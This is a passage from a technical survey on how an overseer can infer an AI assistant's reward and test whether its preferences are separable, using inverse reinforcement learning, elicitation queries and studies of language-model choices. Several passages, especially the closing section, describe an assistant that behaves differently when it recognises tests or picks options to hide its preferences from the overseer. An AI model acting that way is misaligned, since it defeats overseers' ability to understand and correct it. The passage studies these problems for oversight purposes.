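in which g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb any shaping. Gleave and Toyer show that if the true reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic and all states are linked, then g equals the true reward up to a constant at the global optimum of training. They caution that training may never reach that optimum, and they could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as Atari games meet the condition on states.

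When transitions are random, linked states aren't enough to recover the reward. Cao and colleagues give the counterexample of an environment with a single action that can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but an agent with only one action reveals nothing about its reward. Their theorem covers random transitions only if each state has at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

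The state-only assumption is strong. In the script example, the penalty for testing applies to an action. An overseer can check whether some state-only reward fits the policy, but even if one does, the agent's own reward may depend on its actions.

### The agent's way of planning

Everything so far has assumed a known rule connecting the reward to the behaviour, such as always taking the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule a planner, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

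Any reward at all then fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann list three degenerate explanations that always work:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

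Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves behaviour unchanged. An assistant that tests its scripts might be maximizing the risk-penalty reward or minimizing the negative of that reward. Observing it in more environments doesn't necessarily help distinguish the two, since both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. With a few extra lines to apply the planner to the reward, any such program also yields the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate explanations. The degenerate explanations are therefore always within a small constant of the simplest one, and reversing the signs adds almost no length either. Armstrong and Mindermann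 also argue, as a conjecture, that a realistic account of a human is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. Simplicity fails even without this conjecture, because it cannot identify the true reward if the explanations are tied.

A reward of zero is additive, so if the planner is unrestricted, every policy fits an additive reward. The test can therefore rule out separability only if the overseer assumes a particular planner, and its result is no more reliable than that assumption.

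Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that behaviour alone can't supply. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. But *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that wrong assumptions can badly distort the inferred reward. This includes a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

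Schwarzer and colleagues propose learning the connection between behaviour and reward from tasks with known rewards and recorded behaviour. One network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward in any state. The planner doesn't have to be specified, or even be sensible. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the method inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

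Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone lacks the information that the labels provide. The guarantee holds only if new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, including the same planner. Labels are also hard to obtain for an AI assistant, because the trained system's choices may not fit the reward used in training. The method can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour. If half the training tasks had the risk-penalty reward and half had the testing-bonus reward, a network trained to minimize squared error would predict their average (7 for running a script, 1.7 for testing and −3 for running untested), which is a reward that no agent in the training data had.

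### Keeping every reward that fits

Some recent work keeps the whole set of rewards that fit, called the feasible set, instead of picking one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, build this set from several imperfect demonstrators. For each demonstrator, the observer sets a limit on how far its return could fall short of the best possible. These limits give linear constraints on the reward, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all of them.

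Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of candidate rewards, and Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set if the new demonstrator performs well enough and visits combinations of state and action that the existing data don't cover. Suppose the data cover 50 combinations and the new demonstrator spends 20 percent of its discounted time on others. If rewards are scaled to add up to 1, a declared shortfall below 0.2/50 = 0.004 guarantees a smaller set. But declaring too small a shortfall can exclude the true reward.

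The set still contains the reward that is the same everywhere, which is additive. An overseer looking for an additive reward in the set will therefore always find one, unless they also require the demonstrators to beat some alternatives by a margin. Additivity adds only linear constraints, so in a small environment a linear program can find the smallest and largest risk penalty among the additive rewards that fit. The overseer has learned something about the assistant's attitude to risk if that range is, say, 5 to 7, but if it includes zero, the behaviour is consistent with indifference.

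How the overseer should handle a wide range depends on the purpose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the answer whose worst error over the feasible set is smallest. They call that error the "uninformativeness" of the data for the purpose at hand. If the overseer knows only that the risk penalty in the script example is between 0 and 6, the best answer is 3, with an uninformativeness of 3. But the same data can settle how much better it is to test first than to run at once. Every reward that fits an entropy-regularized assistant's policy gives 4, so the uninformativeness for that question is zero.

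Planning for the worst case can be too cautious and is often hard to compute. Averaging over the feasible set is a compromise, but the result depends on the weights. Lazzati and Metelli point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before any data are collected. They correct for this bias and derive a formula for the average reward, which an agent can use to plan in a new environment. Using the average is sensible when the demonstrator's reward is unknown, but the average is no more likely to be that reward than many others in the set.

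### Predictions in a new environment

Some predictions are safe even though the reward is ambiguous. Suppose a penalty is added to testing and nothing else changes. Under both rewards in the script example, testing first is better by 4, so the overseer can predict, without knowing which reward is right, that an assistant that always takes the best action will keep testing until the penalty exceeds 4. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that, for important classes of predictions like this one, all the rewards that fit the behaviour give the same answer.

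Predictions can fail when the effects of actions change. Suppose the testing tool breaks, so that a script stays untested however many times the assistant runs the tool on it. The assistant knows the tool is broken and can run it again at every step.

| | Run at once | Test once, then run | Keep testing forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-penalty reward | 4 | 2.6 | −10 |
| Testing-bonus reward | 4 | 8 | 44 |

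The assistant stops testing under the risk-penalty reward, since a broken test lowers the reward by 1 and prevents nothing, but under the testing-bonus reward it tests forever and never runs the script. Both rewards are sums over the same three features, and they agreed on every job with a working tool.

This is consistent with the theorem that shaping never changes optimal behaviour in any environment, because the theorem assumes that the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The bonus of 5.4 was originally for reaching the state "tested", which a broken tool never leads to, but the testing-bonus reward gives it for the act of testing. While the tool worked, testing a script always led to the state "tested", so no behaviour on those jobs could show whether the assistant valued the act or the state.

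## Testing separability by asking the system rather than watching it

An overseer can question the assistant by setting up a choice, either describing two plans and asking which is better or giving it a real job on which it has to pick one. For example, instead of waiting for a testing tool to break, the overseer can offer the assistant a job with a broken tool and see whether it runs the test anyway. Such questions can also supply comparisons that are missing from a log. The proofs that weak separability is hard to test depend on those comparisons being missing.

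### Asking for the missing comparisons

Suppose again that each plan has a risk profile z and other features o. *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem* (2018), which studies voters who decide several ballot questions at once, checks separability directly from the definition. It fixes the outcomes outside a group of questions, reads off the voter's ranking inside the group, and repeats this for every other set of outside outcomes. An overseer can do the same by asking:

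1. Hold the other features fixed and ask the assistant to compare risk profiles, two at a time, until they are all ranked.
2. Change the other features and ask again about each pair of neighbours in the ranking.
3. If the assistant reverses any comparison, its preferences are not weakly separable in risk.

As *Preference Elicitation For Single Crossing Domain* (2016) notes, a sorting method such as merge sort can rank n options with a number of questions proportional to n log n. Merge sort needs at most 573 questions to rank 100 risk profiles, whereas asking about every pair would take 4,950. Checking that ranking under each new setting of the other features then takes 99 questions, each comparing a profile with the one just below it. If a consistent assistant still prefers the higher profile every time, its ranking hasn't changed.

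Finding a suitable ranking was the hard part. Now that the assistant has supplied one, the overseer can quickly check the old log for cycles.

The 3SAT construction shows how much difference asking makes. The three choices for the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" conflict with weak separability only if the assistant ranks every q above the corresponding p, and the log contains no choice between a p and its own q. Echenique points out that in the shopping version, only three pairs of bundles in each clause contain the same goods outside the group. These are exactly the pairs that the purchases leave unranked.

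To get the missing information, we can ask the assistant to choose between p₁ and q₁ with a, between p₂ and q₂ with b, and between p₃ and q₃ with c. If it picks the p option at least once, a weakly separable utility fits all six choices. Picking the q option all three times would create a cycle with its earlier choices.

For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, 103 questions are always enough. The first 100 compare each pᵢ with its qᵢ under one new set of other features, and each answer sets one variable to true or false. If every clause is then true, a weakly separable utility fits both the log and the answers. If some clause is false, the overseer asks the three questions for it, using that clause's a, b and c. A consistent assistant has to reverse at least one of its earlier answers, which refutes separability.

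Asking the assistant doesn't solve the original NP-complete problem. If the assistant fails the test, some other weakly separable utility might still fit the log alone, and deciding whether one does is just as hard. But the overseer wants to know how this assistant ranks risks, not whether a hypothetical one could have produced the same log.

### The cost of certainty

To be certain that the ranking of risks never changes, the overseer has to try every setting of the other features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 settings, so checking 100 risk profiles takes about 102,000 questions. With thirty features, it takes more than 100 billion. No method avoids this, because the assistant could swap two neighbouring profiles in one setting and keep the same ranking in all the others. Only a question about that pair in that setting would reveal the swap.

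Testing separability takes far fewer comparisons if only a few attributes can affect any one ranking. Alanazi and colleagues calculated the number needed for networks in which the ranking of each attribute's values may depend on other attributes. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, proving that no ranking depends on another attribute takes about 16 billion comparisons if each ranking could depend on all the other attributes. If each ranking can depend on at most one other attribute, 60 are enough. For each attribute, the overseer asks the system which of the two values it prefers, once under each of two backgrounds that differ in every other attribute. If the preference depends on one of those other attributes, the answer must change.

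Two backgrounds aren't enough if two attributes can matter jointly, because the ranking might change only when both have particular values. With three other attributes, these four backgrounds cover every case:

| Background | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of 0 and 1. If the limit on how many attributes can matter jointly is fixed, the number of backgrounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Each time that limit rises by one, the number of backgrounds needed at least roughly doubles.

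After finding a reversal, the overseer will want to know what caused it. Suppose the assistant prefers a risk of deletion to a risk of a leak in one background, but has the opposite preference in another that differs in eight features. The overseer changes four of the eight and asks again. Either answer narrows the search to four features, at least one of which matters, so repeated halving finds a feature that matters in three questions.

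Alanazi and colleagues combine these steps into a method for learning the whole network. If each of n yes-or-no attributes depends on at most one other, the method needs at most about 2n + e·log₂ n questions, where e is the number of dependencies. With 30 attributes and 10 dependencies, that is about 110 questions. They extend the method to attributes that depend on several others, as long as the dependencies don't form a loop. Choosing the comparisons helps a great deal, because checking such a network against a fixed set of comparisons can be NP-hard.

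Koriche and Zanuttini's earlier method, which Alanazi and colleagues review, also lets the learner propose a complete network and receive a counterexample if the network is wrong. When few attributes matter, this reduces the number of questions to roughly the logarithm of the number of attributes. Alanazi and colleagues doubt that a person could judge a whole network, but note that the learner can instead use the network to predict choices until a prediction fails. This seems practical for an assistant, since its ordinary work would supply the counterexamples.

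### Random checks

An overseer who can accept a small risk of error needs far fewer questions. One random check consists of drawing two risk profiles and two backgrounds, and asking for the same comparison in both. Suppose a fraction ε of all such checks would show a reversal. Then N independent checks all miss with probability

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ e^(−εN),

which is at most δ once N reaches (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). For ε = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, N is 300. If 300 checks show no reversal, the overseer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of comparisons reverse. This takes 600 questions, whether there are ten other features or thirty.

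The guarantee is about averages, so it is weak against rare exceptions. Suppose the assistant reverses its whole ranking in one of 1,024 equally likely backgrounds. A check detects this only if exactly one of its two backgrounds is the exceptional one, which happens about once in 512 checks. All 300 checks would miss it about 56 percent of the time. If the exception were one background in a billion, they would almost certainly miss it.

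The overseer can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from the settings where a reversal would do most harm. Using backgrounds like those in the table also helps, because they are certain to catch any exception that depends on only one or two features. Neither precaution would help much against an exception deliberately tied to a rare combination of many features.

### Choice probabilities

Asking the same question many times gives a probability, which contains more information than a single choice. The usual model is Bradley–Terry. It gives each option i a score θᵢ, and the probability of choosing i over j is

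1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The log-odds of choosing i over j are then θᵢ − θⱼ. If the score is a sum over attributes, raising helpfulness from low to high must change the log-odds by the same amount at every level of risk. The overseer can test this with linear equations, like those used when the policy is known.

Testing these equations requires accurate probabilities. Suppose the log-odds of choosing high helpfulness over low are 1.0 at low risk and 1.1 at high risk, or probabilities of about 73 and 75 percent. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the overseer needs about 4,000 answers to each question, or just one if the system reports its probabilities directly.

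*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) fits a model of this kind to a language model's choices between ways of running a hospital emergency department, each described by two outcomes. The ratio of the fitted coefficients shows how the language model trades one outcome against the other. The choice model includes a term for presentation order, since language models often favour an option for its position. If being listed first adds a constant to an option's log-odds, the overseer can remove that constant by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the option's log-odds.

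Changes of wording can cause similar trouble, but the problem is deeper if the system has no single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to compare items in four tasks, including judging jokes and moral dilemmas. The models' choices formed cycles more often than random noise around one ranking could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

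A mixture can fail the test for additivity even if every part is additive. Suppose attributes a and b are each 0 or 1. Half the time the assistant uses the score 2a + 2b, and half the time it is indifferent. The table compares each option with the option where a = b = 0.

| Option | Probability of beating (0, 0) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| (1, 1) | 0.74 | 1.05 |

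If the log-odds were additive, the last one would be 1.60. An overseer who knew only the probabilities would conclude that the attributes interact, although neither score contains an interaction.

Mixtures also complicate the search for reversals, because the assistant may have used a different ranking the second time. The overseer can allow for this by repeating some questions unchanged and measuring how often the answers reverse. Reversals are evidence that the other features matter only if they are more frequent when those features change.

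### Reward models and derivatives

Sometimes the overseer has a reward function that they can evaluate directly, such as a reward model, a network that developers train to predict which responses people prefer. If its inputs are numbers and it is smooth, they can apply the Leontief–Sono condition. For two goods y₁ and y₂ in the group and one good x outside it, the condition is

∂/∂x [(∂u/∂y₁) / (∂u/∂y₂)] = 0.

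With more than two goods in the group, it is easier to look at the gradient, the list of the reward's derivatives with respect to those goods. Under weak separability, changing x can change the gradient's length but not its direction. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *AI Feynman 2.0*, use this to find the structure of unknown formulas. They fit a neural network to the data, then combine the group's values from one data point with outside values from many others. If the gradients for the group all lie along one line, the group probably enters the formula through a single function. The utility x·y₁ + y₂ isn't weakly separable, and changing x from 1 to 3 turns its gradient by about 27 degrees, from (1, 1) to (3, 1).

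Udrescu and colleagues' test treats opposite gradient directions as the same, so an overseer also has to check that the gradients point the same way. Suppose the reward is x·s(y), where x can be positive or negative. At any given y, the gradients with respect to y all lie along one line, so the reward passes their test. But the ranking of risk profiles reverses when x changes sign, so the reward isn't weakly separable in the sense used here.

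For an additive reward u, the mixed derivative ∂²u/∂x∂y must be zero whenever the variables x and y are in different groups. Udrescu and colleagues warn that their test for additivity, which also uses second derivatives, needs a network with smooth activation functions. Networks built from the popular ReLU function are piecewise linear, so their mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when the variables interact.

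Reward models for language usually score text, which has no derivative with respect to risk. The overseer can instead write four versions of a response: one with both of two features, one with neither, and one with each feature alone. As in the leak example, if the reward is additive, the scores for "both" and "neither" must add up to the same total as the scores for the other two versions.

Engineers use the same idea to simplify optimization problems with many variables. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (2024) describes a recursive version that tests whole sets of variables against each other and splits only the sets that interact. The number of tests grows as N log N, so 1,000 variables take on the order of 10,000 tests, while testing every pair would take 499,500. The method needs a threshold for ignoring rounding errors, and a fixed threshold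 often leads to wrong groupings.

An assistant trained on a reward model that passes these tests may still make choices that don't fit a separable reward. Training may not have reached the best policy for that reward, and it may have taught the assistant to pursue something that was only correlated with high scores.

Even perfect training can leave a difference. Developers often penalize a language model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy's log-odds between two responses are

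(difference in reward) / β + (earlier version's log-odds).

If the earlier version's log-odds weren't additive, the trained assistant's won't be either, even if the reward is additive. Testing the reward model can therefore reveal faults in the training signal, but the overseer has to test the assistant separately.

### Demand as a function

If the overseer can give the assistant any prices and budget they like, they can learn its demand function, meaning what it buys at each combination of prices p and income I. Gauthier and colleagues use this for a test that avoids the NP-hard problem. Write xᵢ for the quantity of good i. The Slutsky term

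Sᵢⱼ = ∂xᵢ/∂pⱼ + xⱼ · ∂xᵢ/∂I

is the effect of good j's price on purchases of good i, after compensating the buyer for the change in purchasing power. Split the goods into two groups. Gauthier and colleagues' condition for the utility to be weakly separable in both groups is that

Sᵢⱼ · (∂xₖ/∂I) · (∂xₗ/∂I) = Sₖₗ · (∂xᵢ/∂I) · (∂xⱼ/∂I)

at all prices and incomes, for all goods i and k in one group and j and l in the other. They assume that demand is smooth and comes from a rational preference, and that income always affects demand for at least one good in each group.

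The economic idea is that goods outside a group can affect purchases within it only by changing how much the buyer spends on the group. With searches as good 1 and a group containing checks and test runs as goods 2 and 3, the condition becomes

S₁₂ / S₁₃ = (∂x₂/∂I) / (∂x₃/∂I),

provided none of these terms is zero. For example, suppose the assistant always spends a third of its credits on each good. With 12 credits and prices of 1, 1 and 2, it buys 4 searches, 4 checks and 2 test runs. One more credit would buy an extra 1/3 of a check and 1/6 of a test run, a ratio of 2. The Slutsky terms are 4/3 and 2/3, which have the same ratio.

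With finite data, the overseer observes purchases on randomly drawn budgets, fits a demand function to them and measures how far it departs from the condition. An exact revealed preference test must never reject data that a separable utility fits. Gauthier and colleagues instead accept a small probability δ of rejecting a separable buyer. In return, their test runs in polynomial time and, with probability at least 1 − δ, detects any demand function more than a distance ε from separability.

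The number of budgets needed can be very large. Under Gauthier and colleagues' general bound, it grows roughly as 1/ε to the power of the number of goods plus three, so with four goods, halving ε multiplies it by about 128. The overseer also has to know in advance how quickly demand can change with prices. They need some limit on how quickly the slopes of demand can change too, because two demand functions can nearly coincide and still have very different slopes. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as existence results, not ready-made procedures.

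If the overseer knows the general form of the utility, choosing each budget based on earlier purchases can greatly reduce the number of budgets needed. For a utility that is a weighted sum of quantities, Gauthier and colleagues cite a result by Balcan and colleagues that this number is proportional to the number of goods times the number of binary digits in the weights. With random budgets, the number also grows with the accuracy the overseer requires.

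### Answers and actions

Asking the assistant is less useful if its answers bear little relation to what it does on real jobs. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found such a gap in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as policies or numbers of lives saved, and fitted a utility to each model's choices. On average, the utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

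The models then did writing and translation tasks, framed as competitions. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Having a high-ranked outcome at stake didn't clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while urging the models to do well clearly improved it in 25.

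So a ranking that predicts a model's answers very well may not affect how hard it works. But the experiment measured effort, so it doesn't show that the models would choose differently between the same outcomes if the choice were real. An overseer can test that by putting pairs of plans from the questionnaire into actual jobs. By the same calculation as before, if answers and actions agree on 300 randomly drawn pairs, they differ on fewer than 1 percent of pairs, with 95 percent confidence. This assumes the assistant doesn't recognize those jobs as tests and behave differently on them.

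## Whether a language model's choices are the kind the tests assume

Economists developed the tests for separability with shoppers in mind. The tests take for granted that

- a single chooser made all the choices;
- its preferences stayed the same throughout;
- the observer knows which options it had;
- it picked what was best by its own lights.

If any of these is false, a log can fail the tests even though the assistant ranks risks the same way whatever a plan costs. A log can also pass for reasons that have little to do with the assistant's preferences.

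### One chooser

A language model can play many roles, depending on its instructions. Suppose it works as a security reviewer on some jobs and as an archivist on others. As a reviewer it chooses to risk deleting files rather than leaking them, and as an archivist it chooses to risk a leak instead. If the security jobs happen to be the expensive ones, an overseer who ignores the roles will conclude that the model's ranking of the two risks depends on cost.

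Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which models satisfied GARP substantially less often when assigned roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers should agree across roles. But a pass then applies to the assistant only in that role. To learn about other roles, an overseer can treat the role as a feature outside the group, like cost, and check whether the ranking of risks stays the same when the role changes.

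A model trained on feedback from many people can still choose like a single agent. The usual method fits one score to everybody's judgments, and an agent that maximized this score would be perfectly consistent. But the score may not represent anyone's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when scores are weighted sums of features, the usual method can score one response above another even if every person who gave feedback preferred the other.

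### Stable preferences

Buchanan and Foster measured how much a model's preferences depend on the wording of the question. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, and required a one-letter answer. For the seven open-weight models, they read the choice probabilities directly from the model's internal scores. For the five commercial models, they relied mostly on repeated questions. They then fitted the utility

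μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. For example, suppose one portfolio returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. A model with this utility takes the riskier one if β is below about 0.0077.

Buchanan and Foster also tried two other wordings with the same portfolios. These are the estimates of β for five of the open-weight models:

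| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

In the example, the fitted utilities of the first three models rank the safer portfolio higher with the original wording but the riskier one higher with either of the other wordings. Gemma 4's estimates hardly change, so the problem is much worse for some models than for others.

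The models' choices were fairly consistent within the original wording. Eleven of the twelve models avoided cycles in more than 95 percent of the triples that could have revealed one, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86 percent. (The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957, but its table lists 0.857 for Haiku.) A model's choices can therefore look consistent within each wording even if no single utility fits them across all wordings.

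The models gave all these answers without reasoning first. When Buchanan and Foster had four models explain their reasoning before answering, the estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050, while the estimate for Gemma 2 rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097. Results from one-letter answers may therefore not apply to agents that reason at length before they act.

The form of the question matters as well as its wording. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and also how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If the person would pay at most $200 for one hotel and $260 for another, and both have the same listed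 price, the consistent answer to the second question is a $60 rise in the price of the second hotel.

Ford and colleagues allowed each item any dollar value and looked for the values that best fitted the average answers. Large inconsistencies remained, particularly between the two kinds of question, and more repetitions wouldn't remove them. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so this is weaker evidence about any preferences of their own.

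Rawat concludes that revealed preference results for language models depend on the prompt, model, version and domain. Rawat recommends using these results to diagnose a particular trained system and warns against treating them as evidence that it has a stable utility function. An overseer should therefore repeat a separability test in several wordings, and again whenever the developer updates the model. Andrews would count contradictions between paraphrases as violations, which seems the right standard for an assistant whose users can phrase a job however they like.

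### A known set of options

A choice shows that the chooser prefers one option to another only if the chooser could have picked either. Even when a question allows only the answers A and B, a language model can write something else. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other answers. Zhou and Ackerman found that some models refused a task when success would fund something harmful, and left those refusals out of their analysis. Excluding them was reasonable for measuring the quality of the work, but an overseer studying preferences should record a refusal as a choice.

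The problem is worse when the assistant has to come up with its own plans. If it runs a script untested because it never thought of testing, its choice is no evidence of its attitude to risk. An overseer who assumes the assistant considered testing will infer that it doesn't mind the risk.

Offering an explicit menu avoids this, but the menu can change the preferences it is supposed to measure. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the original two. This shouldn't affect the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. They scored each model on an index that is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, and six of the twelve models scored about 0.5 or less.

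According to Buchanan and Foster, the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, but their strength is not. The additivity tests that use log-odds depend on the strength of preferences, so an irrelevant third option could make an additive assistant fail them. Tests that use only which plan the assistant picked, such as the linear program for pairwise choices, are less affected.

### Choices that are best by the chooser's own lights

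Some choices reflect habits or mistakes instead of preferences. One common habit is to favour whichever option comes first or has a certain label. Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times.

| Type of pair | Same position both times |
|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% |
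| Higher return in exchange for higher risk | 14% |
| Equally good under the fitted utility | 42% |

The order in which the two portfolios were presented never affected the choice when one was clearly better, but it decided about one in seven of the trade-offs, which are the choices an overseer needs to test separability. An overseer who can ask questions can present each pair in both orders and discard the pairs that order decided. In an ordinary log, each job usually appears only once, so nobody can tell which choices were decided by order.

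Effort is another complication. As the previous section described, Zhou and Ackerman's models worked no harder when success would bring about an outcome they had ranked highly. But when success would fund a harmful cause, judges preferred the resulting entry over one written with no cause at stake only 40.5 percent of the time. The quality of the models' work can therefore depend on its consequences, and an overseer would be wrong to take the weaker entries as a sign of low ability.

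Training can also cause mistakes. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a suboptimal policy without any sign that something is wrong. An assistant that never learned that tests catch errors will skip them, and its log will look like that of an assistant indifferent to risk. Asking the assistant what it expects to happen helps only partly. Andrews cites an earlier study by Yamin and colleagues in which the probabilities that models reported did not fully account for their decisions.

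### Separability itself remains untested

No published study appears to test whether a language model's choices fit a weakly separable utility. Researchers have tested whether the choices satisfy GARP or individual axioms such as transitivity, or have fitted formulas that assume separate terms.

Ford and colleagues come closest. Their test requires the value of an offer to equal the item's value minus its price, so the offer's value is additively separable between the item and money. But they deliberately place no restriction on how an item's features combine, so their test can't show whether a hotel's location counts independently of its comfort. A model may also fail the test only because it answers the two kinds of question differently.

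The utility that Buchanan and Foster fitted is also additively separable. They assumed this form, which is the sum of μ − βμ² and −βσ². It explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the open-weight models' preferences on menus chosen to be informative, but only 48 to 71 percent on random menus. Even a correct formula explains less of the variation when the options differ less, so this drop isn't evidence against additivity.

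A direct test would be easy with the same method. Buchanan and Foster mapped each model's preferences by comparing one base portfolio with a grid of alternatives. Their full grid has 17 levels of return and 10 levels of risk. An additive utility has 26 free parameters to fit the 170 combinations, which leaves 144 restrictions to test. For example, raising the return from 8 to 12 percent must change the log-odds by the same amount at every level of risk. Testing weak separability, however, would require a group of at least two attributes, such as two kinds of risk.

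Andrews proposes another kind of separability test, based on portfolio choices. Suppose a portfolio pays x(s) if state s occurs. Under subjective expected utility, its value is the sum of μ(s)·u(x(s)) over the states, where μ(s) is now the chooser's probability for state s. This utility is additively separable, with one term for each state. In 2015, Echenique and Saito gave an exact test of whether portfolio choices fit this form with a concave u. A linear program can carry out the test. They also gave a version in which u can differ between states. Andrews notes that such tests on data from language models "appear not to exist".

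### Training for consistency

Andrews suggests using consistency tests for training as well as measurement. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, have the model answer them, and penalize it for inconsistent answers, without needing human labels. The proposal covers probabilities, purchases and choices under uncertainty, but includes no experiments.

For purchases, the penalty is 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate the index, another bundle counts as available only if it would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the model spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, below which the choices never contradict each other. In the first example of two inconsistent purchases, the assistant spent 9 credits each day, and the other day's bundle would have cost 6. The index is therefore 6/9, or about 0.67, and the penalty is about 0.33.

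When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 problems with two goods in 2023, its average index was above 0.997 in every domain they tried, leaving little inconsistency to penalize. Andrews expects richer problems to be more demanding. Adding goods alone would make them less demanding, because Crawford and Tian showed that almost any ten purchases of 24 goods satisfy GARP. The developer would also need either many more budgets, which is feasible with a language model, or a stricter requirement such as separability.

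Once developers train a model to satisfy GARP, passing a GARP test is weaker evidence that a stable goal guides its behaviour. Suppose a model with such a goal always passes, and a model without one passes 10 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model has a stable goal by 10. If training raises the pass rate of models without a stable goal to 90 percent, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. The trained model may be more consistent on problems of this kind, but the training explains that consistency whether or not any goal carries over to the rest of its work.

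A pass also says nothing about which goal the model has. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B), one to be nearly indifferent to risk (β = 0.0001) and the other to be more averse to it (β = 0.0045). Among other things, they penalized cycles, favouring a label and reacting to a worse third option, which are things their diagnostic tests measure. On portfolios that they had kept out of training, the copies avoided cycles in 100 and 96 percent of the triples. Yet their estimated β's were 0.000087 and 0.00456, which differ by a factor of about 50. (The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals. By its own standard errors, both lie just outside, though the estimates are close.)

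A developer can preserve some of the evidence by leaving whole kinds of choice out of the training. If a model learned to be consistent only on budget problems, its choices between real plans would still be evidence about what guides those choices.

### A chooser that knows it is observed

An assistant may also choose differently because of what its choices reveal. Suppose it picks plan a when offered a and b, but picks b when offered a, b and c. No fixed ranking of the plans fits both choices. The assistant might avoid a in the second case because picking it would suggest to the overseer that the assistant prefers a to c, which it may want to hide.

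Cummings, Echenique and Wierman study choosers of this kind in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice* (2014). Each chooser ranks pairs, where a pair is the option it picks and the list of preferences the observer will infer from that pick. Any set of choices fits some ranking of this sort, even if the chooser always prefers to reveal less.

Separability requires that if a is better than b when both reveal the same information, then a is better than b whatever information they both reveal. This gives the chooser a definite underlying ranking of the options. Cummings and colleagues prove that even under this restriction, choices can't identify the ranking, because any set of choices is compatible with any underlying ranking.

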